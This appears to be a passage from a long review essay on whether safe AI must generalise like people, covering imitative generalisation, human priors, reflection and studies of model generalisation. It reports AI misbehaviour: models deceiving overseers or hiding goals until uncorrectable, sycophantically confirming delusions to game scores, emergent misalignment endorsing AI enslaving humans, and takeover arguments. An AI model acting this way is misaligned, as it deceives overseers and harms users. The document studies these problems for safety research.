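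The programme aims at explicit generalisation because its author doubts the alternatives will be enough. A system guided by corrections might eventually learn to generalise well, but it might first learn to hide its mistakes. A more intelligent system might work out what people would want in a new situation without wanting it itself. If engineers could write down the method of generalising, they could build it into the system's goals from the start.

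People are thought to extend their values to new situations in three stages. They notice that a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters, find the concepts that describe it properly, and then weigh those concepts to reach a verdict. The researcher thinks language models are good at the weighing but poor at the earlier stages, and tried an example on Claude Fable 5. In an old story, Plato defined a human being as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. The researcher described the chicken only as a small pale fellow, held by the neck, who was supposedly too stupid to be human. The model recognised the story but concluded that the fellow was human.

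This is weak evidence of a human advantage. It comes from one question to one model, and the researcher concedes that people given the same description would probably have said the same. A commenter pointed out that the people in the story could see the chicken, whereas the model had only a few words. The example does show that a verdict can depend entirely on which features someone chooses to mention, which matters for values because a skilful description can make slavery sound like affection.

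Human feedback is a harder example. Many proposals would have a machine defer to what an informed person says when nobody is coercing her. Pointing a gun at her is obviously coercion. But if her child is about to die and there is no time to explain, she would want the machine to tell her so and pressure her to act. She would not want it to let the danger develop so that it could apply that pressure, or to take over the world to make sure that nobody ever coerced her. Each exception depends on more of her other values, so the researcher argues that engineers cannot make a machine safe by defining "uncoerced" or "informed" separately.

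The examples make a good case that the problem is real, but they help much less with the solution. The programme's author describes what an algorithm should achieve, not how it would work, and has chosen not to share all the details. The author, who may try to sell the resulting systems, also admits that the same skill would make AI systems more capable in general, which is a risk if they fail to generalise human values. When a reader asked how anyone could verify success, the answer was that researchers could test, and partly prove, that a system generalises human values at least as well as any human would. Whoever marks such a test has to choose which humans supply the correct answers, and those humans need to have answers for the situations being tested. *Broadening the training set for alignment* sets a similar goal, that machines should generalise ethical judgements as well as some humans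 do, and the word "some" raises the same difficulty.

### Theories that agree until the numbers change

People may not have a settled answer on the most important new cases. One reason, which Scott Alexander discussed in his 2018 essay *The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life*, is that moral theories can agree about ordinary lives and disagree wildly about extreme cases. Ordinary life then gives people no practice in choosing between the theories.

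In population ethics, for example, one theory ranks outcomes by the total welfare of everyone in them, and another by the average. The total is the average multiplied by the number of people, so the two theories always agree when the outcomes being compared have the same number of people. The table uses made-up scores to compare a choice facing a town with a choice about the distant future.

| Outcome | People | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
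|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town without a new clinic | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 50 |
| Town with a new clinic | 1,000 | 55 | 55,000 | 55 |
| Smaller future | 10 billion | 80 | 800 billion | 80 |
| Larger future | 1 trillion | 1 | 1 trillion | 1 |

Both theories favour the clinic, and they would agree about a million such choices, so making all of them correctly would not show which theory a person followed. The theories disagree about the distant future, where the total is higher with a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, and the average is higher with ten billion people who are doing very well. They can disagree even about the decision to have a child, but only slightly. Adding one person with a welfare of 40 to the town without a clinic raises the total by 40 and lowers the average by about a hundredth of a point.

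This is the same problem as in the husky example, except that nobody can check the answer by observation. Many people dislike what both theories imply. The average theory, for example, implies that it could be wrong to add a happy person to a world of even happier ones. Philosophers have proposed many alternatives, but each has some consequence that most people find hard to accept.

Disagreement between theories can also grow gradually. Suppose two theories score every possible outcome, and the scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. An outcome that only one in a million others would beat on the first theory scores about 4.75 standard deviations above average. Its expected score on the second theory is 0.9 × 4.75, or about 4.28 standard deviations above average, which about nine outcomes in a million would beat. The more outcomes there are to choose from, the more likely it is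 that different ones will score highest on the two theories. People usually choose from a short list, but a powerful AI system might search a very long one, and would then reach the disagreements sooner than people do.

Carlsmith's point that unclear cases often matter less applies to the self-copying program, but not to a choice between two futures for humanity, which is both unclear and extremely important. He counts decisions about settling space among the sensitive questions that people might leave until they have better help. Waiting is sensible, provided that nothing done in the meantime decides those questions by default.

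### Disagreement between people

People disagree about ordinary cases too. In the Netherlands a doctor may, under strict conditions, end the life of a patient who asks for it, while in many other countries this is a serious crime. A machine trained on the judgements of one country would fail a test based on another country's judgements. If it were trained on everyone's judgements, it might learn a compromise that nobody holds.

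Such disagreements don't prove that people's fundamental values differ. One person may oppose assisted dying because she expects relatives to put pressure on the sick, and might change her mind if good evidence showed that they didn't. Another may think that nobody should ever end an innocent life, and no evidence about relatives would change his mind. A survey that recorded only whether people were for or against would count their answers as the same, although they would extend their views to new cases quite differently. People's agreement on current questions is therefore weak evidence that they will agree on new ones.

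Human disagreement also weakens the assumption that any human is a safer guide than any machine. In one forum discussion, a commenter guessed that another participant's judgements about the future, after a day's thought, would be closer to those of Claude Opus 4 than to those of most people. No measurement supports this guess, and the model is old. The commenter added that letting that model control the future would still be a bad idea, because a system that agrees with someone about most things can act disastrously on the rest.

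### Reflection, and who chooses how to do it

The usual reply is that the standard should be what people would think after reflection, rather than what they think now. Supporters of the two population theories might agree if they had long enough to examine the arguments. A person asking whether some strange future would count as human flourishing can go beyond her existing definition by imagining that future, noticing how she feels about it, arguing with friends and changing her mind. On this view, she can extend the concept well to new cases because she can draw on all of her moral reasoning. A machine that has learned only how people used the term in the past can't draw on that reasoning unless it can also predict where it would lead.

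The commenter who compared people with Claude hoped that most people would end up with quite similar values after a very long period of reflection, because they share most of the feelings that make experiences good or bad for them. But the commenter put the probability at only 70%. Those feelings might differ more than we think, and not only in rare cases such as psychopathy. People also begin with different desires and would design the period of reflection differently, which might lead them to different values.

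The conclusions a single person reaches through reflection can also depend on her experiences along the way. Suppose she believes that painful experiments on pigs are acceptable if they save human lives, but that the same experiments would be wrong on a human being who understood no more than a pig. She also believes that only a creature's mental abilities determine how we may treat it. These beliefs are inconsistent, so she has to give one up. After a year of reading about animal minds, she may keep the principle about mental abilities and reject the experiments. After a year on a ward with children who need new hearts, she may instead continue to accept the experiments and decide that being human matters in itself. Either way, her beliefs are in equilibrium, and she might see the change as an improvement.

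She could try to do both, but the result might still depend on the order and on when she stopped. When a group reflects together, the result can depend just as much on the rules for combining their conclusions. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have thought as hard as they can about how to spend a fund, and still rank the options differently.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | parks | schools | clinics |
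| Ben | schools | clinics | parks |
| Chloe | clinics | parks | schools |

Three voters prefer parks to schools, schools to clinics, and clinics to parks, each by two votes to one. They vote on two options, and the winner then faces the remaining option. If they begin with parks against schools, clinics win. If they begin with schools against clinics, parks win, and if they begin with clinics against parks, schools win. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides the result, even though no voter has changed her mind or made a mistake.

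An amplified judgement therefore isn't a single standard until somebody specifies the extra time, information and help. People could reflect on which procedure to use, but they would need a procedure for that too. They could require that using a procedure to choose between procedures leads them back to the same one, but several might pass this test. A tradition of trusting elders would probably pass, and so would a tradition of questioning everything.

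Defining the right answer as what people would endorse on reflection therefore works better for some questions than for others. Almost any way of reflecting that starts from ordinary human attitudes will condemn torture for fun, so a machine could treat that verdict as settled without knowing which way of reflecting is best. There may be several human answers about the size of the future population or the experiments on pigs, and the definition doesn't determine which is right. A cautious designer could have the machine act only on verdicts that many ways of reflecting share, and leave the remaining questions to people for as long as possible. But leaving things as they are is also a decision, since the pigs would remain in the laboratory while people deliberated.

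Help from AI adds a further difficulty, because a machine that chooses which arguments a person hears, and in what order, may be able to lead her to any of several conclusions that she would sincerely endorse. The researcher on value generalisation points out that a machine that follows people's present values could do this in good faith. People do not yet have rules for some of the ways it might influence them, so the machine could not recognise from their present values that it was pressuring them.

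## Training models to generalise as people do

Collecting labels from people isn't enough to make a machine generalise as they do, because a network extends those labels to new cases according to its own inductive bias. In *Learning the prior* (2020), Paul Christiano, who was then working on AI alignment at OpenAI, suggested making the machine use people's prior as well as their labels. He thought the difference between a network's prior and a person's was a safety problem as well as a waste of data.

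### Why a network's prior might be unsafe

Christiano gave the example of a developer who trains a network on forecasting questions from the last few years, then asks it about the years ahead. Many functions fit the old questions, and which one the network learns depends on details such as which is easiest for the training algorithm to find. Christiano thought the network's answers would be far from what a person would ideally believe after learning from the same data.

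Careful and careless developers use the same kinds of network, but Christiano gave two reasons for thinking that this problem still makes AI less safe. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical review written for a training programme in alignment research, sets them out. One is about questions whose answers nobody can check. A network could learn to give the most accurate answer, or the answer that will look best to its overseers. Looking good may be the simpler policy, because it depends only on what people can verify, so a network biased towards simplicity may well learn it.

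The other reason is that a system might have a goal unrelated to forecasting, and forecast well only because its developers would change it if it didn't. It would have an excellent record until it stopped expecting anyone to correct it.

Christiano suspected that a poor prior makes such systems more likely. He imagined a programming language so inefficient that programmers have to type every character ten times. To use made-up numbers, a 1,000-character program would then take 10,000 characters. A programmer could shorten it by writing a 200-character interpreter for an ordinary language, which takes 2,000 characters, and adding the program in its ordinary form, for a total of 3,000. A learner that looks for short programs would therefore find one that contains an interpreter for a better language. Similarly, a network with a poor prior might predict best by learning an inner program that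 reasons about the world with a better prior, and that program might have goals nobody chose.

This argument is theoretical, and Christiano said it was unclear how serious the problem would be in practice. But it explains why he wanted to change the prior itself. If the whole system already used the best available prior, an inner program would have no advantage from using its own.

### Imitative generalisation step by step

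Barnes calls a simplified version of Christiano's proposal *imitative generalisation*. In her husky example, z stands for written instructions on how to label photographs. According to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, the developers would take these steps:

1. Ask people how plausible various instructions are, and train a model to predict their answers. This gives Prior(z).
2. Show people one photograph x at a time, ask how likely a label y is if the instructions are true, and train a model to predict those answers too. This gives P(y | x, z).
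3. Search for the instructions that maximise log Prior(z) + the sum of log P(y | x, z) over all the labelled photographs.
4. Give the winning instructions to people, who use them to label a random sample of the new photographs.
5. Train a model on those labels and use it for the rest of the new photographs.

People find it hard to put a number on how plausible something is, so they would instead judge which of two sets of instructions was more plausible. As the search reached new kinds of instructions, the developers would collect more judgements about them.

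The quantity in step 3 comes from writing Bayes' theorem in logarithms. The winning instructions are therefore the ones a person would find most probable if she could take every labelled photograph into account, although nobody has to consider more than one photograph at a time. The table gives an example with invented numbers and base-10 logarithms.

| | Wolf-like dog | White pixels | White pixels, if easier to apply |
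|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Log prior | −2.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Probability people give each correct label | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Sum of log likelihoods for 100 photographs | −4.6 | −4.6 | −0.4 |
| Score | −6.6 | −9.6 | −5.4 |

In the first two columns the rules fit equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior, which favours the wolf-like dog rule by 1,000 to 1. People who follow that rule will label a husky on grass correctly, and the final model will learn from their labels.

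The last column shows how this could go wrong. Labellers may be more certain how much white a photograph contains than whether a dog looks like a wolf. If they give each correct label a probability of 0.99 under the white-pixel rule and 0.90 under the other rule, the white-pixel rule overtakes the other after 73 photographs. A more detailed description of the dog might reverse this. The human prior therefore protects reliably only if people can describe the right rule well enough to apply it.

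Someone asked Barnes how this differs from rewarding a system for accurate predictions and penalising it for suspicious explanations. She answered that such a system's explanations might have nothing to do with how it made its predictions. In imitative generalisation, people make the predictions from the instructions, so the instructions score well only if they help people predict accurately.

### What the network still contributes

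A reader of Christiano's post asked whether he had only moved the problem, since a network with a strange prior still has to predict what people would say. Christiano replied that this network trains on a random sample of the new cases, so it never has to handle cases that differ in kind from its training set, and that networks do well under those conditions.

The network's own bias still matters a little, so two networks of different designs would answer some questions differently even after training on the same human labels. Christiano also expected an image classifier trained this way to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples.

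Rare failures are a bigger worry. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 human answers and then answers 10,000 more questions of the same kind, and each of its answers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being disastrous. It has a 90% chance of getting through training without a disastrous answer and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano accepted that a representative sample guarantees good performance only on average. He still thought the scheme was an advance, because without it developers wouldn't know which answers to the new questions were good, even on average.

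*Notes on Learning the Prior* doubts that the sample could be fully representative, since a model might learn to tell the date or detect that its developers can no longer modify it. A system with hidden goals could therefore answer as people would throughout training and stop later. Christiano proposed the scheme partly to avoid this danger, but *Notes on Learning the Prior* finds no strong argument that the scheme removes it.

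### Judging instructions too long to read

People may also be bad judges of which instructions are plausible. One critic told Barnes that people assign poor priors even to fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason we need science. Barnes replied that science is mostly collecting data and measuring how well theories fit them. Scientists still need a prior to choose among the theories that fit, and they use one when they prefer simple, elegant theories.

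That answer is reasonable for one theory at a time, but useful instructions might be enormous. Christiano suggested that z could be a whole library of facts and rules of thumb, with AI systems finding the relevant passages for each question. A person could probably use such a library to label a photograph of a dog, since she would need only the pages on similar dogs, but she would have to assess the whole library to judge its prior probability.

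If a library contains 1,000 independent statements and she is 99% sure of each, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the statements depend on each other, the probability could be much higher or lower, and she can't find out by checking a few at a time. Suppose someone rolls a four-sided die, and consider two sets of three statements about the result:

| Statements | Chance that any given pair is true | Chance that all three are true |
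|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 1/4 | 0 |

Someone who checks every statement and every pair of statements in two sets may find no difference between the sets, even though one of them contradicts itself. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses an example of this kind to show how a dishonest AI system could mislead a human judge by citing only small groups of statements. Geoffrey Irving, who raised the problem in 2022, hoped that small groups would usually be enough, provided that researchers first worked out when they fail.

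### Deferring to an amplified judgement

Barnes conceded that people aren't necessarily good at assigning priors, but said we have no way to get a better prior than the best one amplified judgement can provide. If the amplified judges thought the network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. So she argued that, in theory, the scheme should do at least as well as the alternative.

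This assumes that the amplified judges can tell when the network's prior is better. A doctor who can defer to a diagnostic program may still be less accurate than the program, because she may overrule it when it is right. More time and help would make the judges less likely to make this mistake, but wouldn't guarantee that they defer when they should.

If the judges did adopt the network's prior, it is doubtful whether the standard would still be human. They would have endorsed the resulting generalisations, which is enough for the defining claim, but they might never have made those generalisations themselves. A lot depends on why they endorsed the prior. If they did so because the network's forecasts had come true more often than theirs, the real standard would be predictive success, and the judges would only be measuring it. But no forecast results can settle whether experiments on pigs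 are acceptable, so the judges would have to rely on their own values, and the standard would remain human.

Judges could sensibly use the network's prior for protein folding and their own for ethics. They would have to be careful about extending the network's prior from questions they can check to ones they can't. Christiano originally worried about a network that does well on the questions judges can check but gives merely pleasing answers to the others. Its record on the checkable questions wouldn't reveal this.

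### Whether the instructions fit into human terms

Even a perfect judge of plausibility would need instructions they could understand. Barnes points out that explaining in words how to recognise a breed of dog is probably much harder than showing someone a few examples. Written instructions containing everything a vision network has learned would be extremely long. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling photographs from text alone, who would have to calculate where the edges were from the individual pixels.

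Barnes's alternative is to let z be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. The blind labeller could then read that the parts for pointed ears and a fluffy coat were active. But the notes might be false. The note "husky detector", attached to the part that detects snow, would fit the labelled photographs just as well. Barnes hopes people would catch this through their prior, because anyone who inspected the network would see the "husky detector" respond to snow without any contribution from ears or fur.

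Research that Kim (2023) describes in *Alignment and Interpretability* gives some reason to doubt that people would notice. In 2018 she and her colleagues studied heat maps meant to show which pixels a network relied on, and found that the maps looked virtually the same after they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones. Heat maps are cruder than the notes Barnes has in mind, but people had found them convincing even though they revealed little about what the network had learned.

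Christiano later came to think that z would have to reflect the structure of the trained network, and Irving thought it would probably end up as the network's weights. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that imitative generalisation might then collapse into a version of an older idea, *Microscope AI*, in which people study a trained network and use what they learn from it without deploying the network. People would then be trying to understand what the network had learned, rather than using their own prior to choose between rules before a network had learned any.

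### Tests of parts of the scheme

Nobody appears to have tested imitative generalisation as a whole. The closest recent experiment is *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, by Caleb Biddulph and colleagues (2026). One language model attempted tasks by following written instructions, while another saw the scores and rewrote the instructions to raise them. Whatever the system learned therefore had to appear in the instructions. A reader commented on the similarity to imitative generalisation and said he knew of no empirical work on that proposal.

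The researchers deliberately used flawed scoring. In one task, the model scored well by agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI uncritically and correcting users who checked its advice. The rewritten instructions usually described this strategy openly, telling the model to use a user's history to decide whether to confirm or debunk the delusion. When the researchers had the exploitative passages removed, the model cheated less and did better by the standard they cared about.

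In two of the three tasks, however, no written instructions scored as well as ordinary training, which changes a network's weights. This supports Barnes's concern that some knowledge is hard to put into words, though the researchers expect better methods to narrow the gap. The behaviour also sometimes persisted after the trick was removed. An instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" still tended to make the model confirm people's delusions, which a reader of the instruction might not have expected.

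Imitative generalisation should be less prone to this problem, because it scores instructions by what people would predict from them. Biddulph and colleagues used a language model instead of people to read the instructions, and their method did not favour instructions that people found plausible. Their results are therefore evidence about whether a system can express what it learns in words, but not about whether a human prior makes it generalise better.

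Other researchers have worked on the prior. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a system that considers rules stated in ordinary language and translates them into Python code to calculate how well they fit the examples. The researchers fitted the system's prior to human judgements, without needing anyone to write down a rule. This is close to the first three steps of Barnes's procedure, on a small scale. They also found that a language model on its own was not effective at reasoning from examples, though newer models may do better.

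Engineers can also give a network a prior through its early training. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), McCoy and Griffiths first trained a network on many artificial languages, which gave it a bias that helps it learn a language quickly, and then trained it on English. To do this, they had to specify the prior well enough to generate examples from it. Nobody can yet do that for everything a person assumes when looking at a photograph of a dog.

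### Whether more human-like models perform better

If the human sense of similarity is a good inductive bias, models that share it should learn well from little data. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, found that the vision models whose sense of similarity agreed most with people's did well after seeing only a few examples, but so did the models that agreed least, and those in between did worse. Being like people therefore seemed to be one way to learn efficiently, but not the only way. Because the study compared different models, it doesn't show whether making a given model more human-like would improve it.

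In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tested this by changing the models. They started with people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures. They adjusted a large vision model until it made similar choices, then used it to produce a much larger set of imitation human judgements about other photographs. Finally, they trained several other vision models on those judgements.

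They also collected new human answers to see whether the models had become more human-like. The table shows how often the models chose the same picture as most people. Random guessing would match the majority choice 33% of the time.

| What the three pictures required | Models before | Models after | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
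| Noticing fine differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Recognising the boundary of a category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The biggest improvement was on broad categories. Before the training, one model treated lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Afterwards it placed them nearer to other animals. The models could score above the level of agreement between people because the correct answer was the majority's choice, and individuals often disagree with it.

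The models also improved on standard machine-learning tests. When they had to learn each category from a single labelled photograph, performance rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. All the models also improved on tests where the photographs came from different subgroups of a category than those used in training. On a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points, about as much as with the best methods designed to raise it.

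This is better evidence than a correlation would be that a human inductive bias can help a machine, including out of distribution. But in most of the tests, the models sorted pictures into categories that people had devised, which gave a human sense of similarity an advantage. Some of those categories do reflect real relationships, as grouping lizards with other animals reflects their common ancestry. The evidence would be stronger if the same training helped a model predict something that doesn't depend on human categories, such as which mushrooms are poisonous.

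### Whether human judgement limits what machines discover

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that relying on human judgement limits what AI systems can achieve. They object to rewards from people who rate an action without seeing its consequences. A system trained this way can't discover a better strategy if the raters don't appreciate it. Silver and Sutton want systems to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. People can still report some of these, for instance by saying whether a cake tasted good.

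Their argument is supported by the chess program AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Kim reports that it beat the best chess program after four hours of training. In one position it gave up its queen, which players value at 9 points, for pieces worth 6, with no immediate gain, in order to control the board in the long term. A trainer who rewarded moves that looked sound to a strong player might well have discouraged this trade.

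Kim and her colleagues also tried to teach AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters. They looked for ideas that human games did not explain well and kept only those that another AI system could learn. This test removed 96% of the candidates. They then showed the grandmasters what AlphaZero would play in some example positions. All of the grandmasters did better on new positions afterwards, some significantly, but there were ideas that none of them learned. So people can learn some ideas that a machine discovered without them, at least after heavy selection, but apparently not all.

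Imitative generalisation limits what a system can discover because people have to be able to use the instructions. An idea that no grandmaster can learn will score badly, however many games it would have won, because no grandmaster can say which moves follow from it. The human prior doesn't by itself set a limit, since enough data can outweigh a low prior, as in the number game. An idea that starts a billion to one behind its rival but makes each result twice as likely would be ahead after 30 results.

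Silver and Sutton's case is strongest when results come quickly and are easy to measure, as in chess or baking. Experience helps much less with the questions that concerned Christiano, where the results come too late or nobody can check them. Even where results are plentiful, someone has to decide which of them to reward. The boat-racing program learned from the results of its own actions, but it was rewarded for collecting bonuses, so it learned to circle for them.

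## Whether a safe AI system must generalise like a person

People can't try an AI system on every case before relying on it, so they watch it handle some cases, guess how it would handle others, and use it where they expect it to do well. If it generalises in a way they don't expect, it will tend to fail where they saw no need to check. This is the reasoning behind the practical claim that a safe AI system must generalise like a person. Suppose warehouse workers have seen a robot stop for people many times. One of them walks in front of it carrying a large box, and it doesn't stop, because it has learned to stop only for shapes with a visible head and arms. That rule fitted every case the workers had seen, but they would never have guessed it.

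### How people judge what a model can do

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured this kind of guessing. In an ordinary test, the examiner fixes the questions in advance. In everyday use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they have seen the model do. Let h(x | f) be the share of question x in the work people give to a model f, and let t(x) be 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then

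performance in use = sum of h(x | f) × t(x) over all questions x

Because h depends on the model, a model can be at least as good as another on every question and still perform worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus gives it only arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. After seeing the second model solve a hard calculus problem, the same user trusts it with all three subjects and gives it equal numbers of questions on each, so a third of its answers are wrong.

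To find out how people make such guesses, the researchers asked participants online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer didn't change people's expectations about the second. Given one pair that did change people's expectations and one that didn't, a small language model trained on the judgements could tell which was which 81% of the time. Its predictions suggest that people revise their expectations more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, and that failing an easy question makes them doubt a model's ability to answer a hard one.

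These habits are sensible for judging people, but they misled the respondents about Llama-2, a model from 2023. After seeing it correctly answer a question about household spending, they became more confident that it could solve an arithmetic problem, but it got the problem wrong. It kept track of players swapping positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical problem. It correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which act was clearly wrong when one person stabbed someone and another took away his son's games for skipping school.

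Vafa and colleagues also scored how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. The score was people's confidence in the model when it was right, and their doubt when it was wrong, with doubt multiplied by a weight that was larger for more cautious users. The table shows the scores for four of the models, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | User acts if over 50% confident | Over 90% confident | Over 99% confident |
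|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best when mistakes counted little and worst when they counted very heavily. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, but the reversal is small. At the heaviest weighting, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. That was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, a much weaker model. The researchers also used a small language model to estimate people's expectations, and the people they surveyed had seen only one answer from a model they couldn't identify. All eight models are now old, but the study is still useful for showing that people's guesses follow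 regular patterns and that a more capable model doesn't automatically fit them better.

Later work suggests that people guess badly because they treat models as if they were human. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that tasks difficult for a person are also difficult for a language model. It also credits Vafa and colleagues with finding that people can use someone's performance on one task to predict how that person will do on another, but do poorly when predicting a language model's performance in the same way. This would directly support the practical claim, but the main text of the 2024 paper doesn't report the comparison.

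Researchers can make the same mistake. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when language models substitute for people in behavioural research, their human-like answers lead researchers to expect human-like generalisation. Psychologists have spent years learning how people's answers can mislead them, but they have no such experience with models. For example, in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), models did not consistently match people's answers about moral scenarios after the researchers reworded the scenarios.

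A machine that behaved exactly like a person could also surprise people. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) found that people expect different responses to the same question from an AI system and from another person. The researchers hypothesised that people want more objective information from the AI system. But the models tended to assume that users were looking for validation, as they might be with a friend. Someone who asks whether her business plan is any good may want encouragement from her sister and an assessment from the model. The practical claim therefore gives designers a reason to make systems generalise as people expect them to, which is not always how a person would generalise.

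### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models could generalise in a way that specialists hadn't expected. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model about other subjects. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious or otherwise misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. A version of the paper published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates as high as 50% for some models.

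Before publishing, the researchers asked others in the field to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those people rated the actual results as very surprising. An overseer who shared their expectations would have tested the model's code and had no reason to ask for its views on humanity.

One of their comparisons helps explain the result. When the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a class on computer security, the model learned to write the same code without becoming broadly misaligned. The misalignment therefore seems to have depended on what the code implied about the assistant's intentions. Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity inside such models that they called a "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a model behave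 worse. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues offered an explanation based on inductive bias. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or to be harmful in general, and both fit the examples. They could produce the narrow version only by penalising the model for changing its behaviour on other subjects. The general version fitted the training data better with a smaller change to the network, so ordinary training favoured it.

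Emergent misalignment is good evidence that people can't yet predict how models will generalise, but weaker evidence that models generalise in an inhuman way. Someone who learned that a programmer had secretly sabotaged 6,000 pieces of work would also expect him to behave badly elsewhere, and would think better of him if he had done it for a security class. The model may have used a very human idea of bad character. It is strange that the model applied this idea to itself, since a person who had copied out the same code as an exercise would probably have kept her old opinions.

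### The dispute over corrigibility

In 2018, alignment researchers argued about whether safety requires human-like generalisation. They did so under Wei Dai's (2018) forum post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* Dai asked whether a machine could learn to be *corrigible*, which he described as roughly being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. He was replying to Paul Christiano, who hoped to build a trustworthy system from many small steps that people could supervise. Each supervisor would see only a small piece of a task, as protection against manipulation.

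Wei Dai compared the supervisors to expert translators. A translator knows far more about a language than she can put into words, but she can't use most of that knowledge if she sees only one word at a time. He thought that being helpful without overstepping similarly relies on a sense of what other people want that nobody can fully describe, so supervisors who saw only fragments would take instructions too literally and miss ambiguities in them.

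A commenter called zhukeepa applied this worry to machines in general. He gave the example of an awkward friend who goes on dates with clever replies written on slips of paper and reads from them when he runs out of things to say. It is easy to persuade the friend to stop using the slips, but much harder to explain what was wrong with them in a way that prevents his next similar mistake. The commenter thought a machine could play Go or prove theorems safely without generalising as people do. For sufficiently open-ended tasks, however, he expected a well-meaning machine that generalised differently to cause a catastrophe by accident, unless people could break the work into narrow tasks.

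Christiano agreed that AI systems will probably generalise differently from people, but thought that safety shouldn't depend on detailed claims about how they will generalise. He wanted a system that was trying to do what its user wanted, and above all one that wouldn't actively work against her. Suppose a user asks a system to make money, and it hacks into a bank without realising that she would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence. The system would be incorrigible if it had hidden the theft because it knew she would stop it. He expected any competent system to avoid the mistake, and thought that even if it didn't, the user would usually be able to correct it.

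Much of the disagreement was about how often an honest mistake would be both subtle and catastrophic. Christiano thought such mistakes were rare. The examples he thought of were mostly like accidentally starting a nuclear war, and he didn't think human-like generalisation would protect especially well against that. He also thought a machine could recognise most dangerous decisions by fairly simple signs, such as being irreversible or using a lot of resources. A machine wouldn't need a refined moral sense to see that a binding agreement covering all its future behaviour is a serious matter.

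The commenter also thought that a machine had to recognise which decisions its user would consider serious, so that it could check with her first. To have a 99% chance of catching all of 1,000 such decisions, a machine whose errors are independent can miss only about one in 100,000 on average. Christiano's simple signs might help it meet this demanding standard, because it can treat far too many decisions as serious without doing much harm.

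Emergent misalignment gives each side some support. It shows that a model can go wrong in ways its trainers wouldn't have thought to look for, as the commenter feared. But if specialists can't predict how a model will generalise, they also can't promise that it will generalise like a person, so Christiano had good reason not to want safety to depend on that.

### Whether alien motives lead to catastrophe

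In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would be fatal because its motives would be alien. Carlsmith examines the argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he wrote before joining Anthropic. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Current methods produce AI systems with a tangle of strange motives that happened to earn rewards in training.
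2. The world such a system would like best is almost worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent system could take over and create that world.
4. So if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, the result will be a catastrophe.

Carlsmith doubts the first step. Language models learn from human writing what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, so training can attach their motives to those concepts. Natural selection could not have attached our motives to genetic fitness, because our ancestors had no concept of it. He also complains that pessimists count all strange behaviour as evidence for their view but don't count the many cases of good behaviour against it. Still, he finds it plausible that future systems will have alien motives, and his main argument grants that they will.

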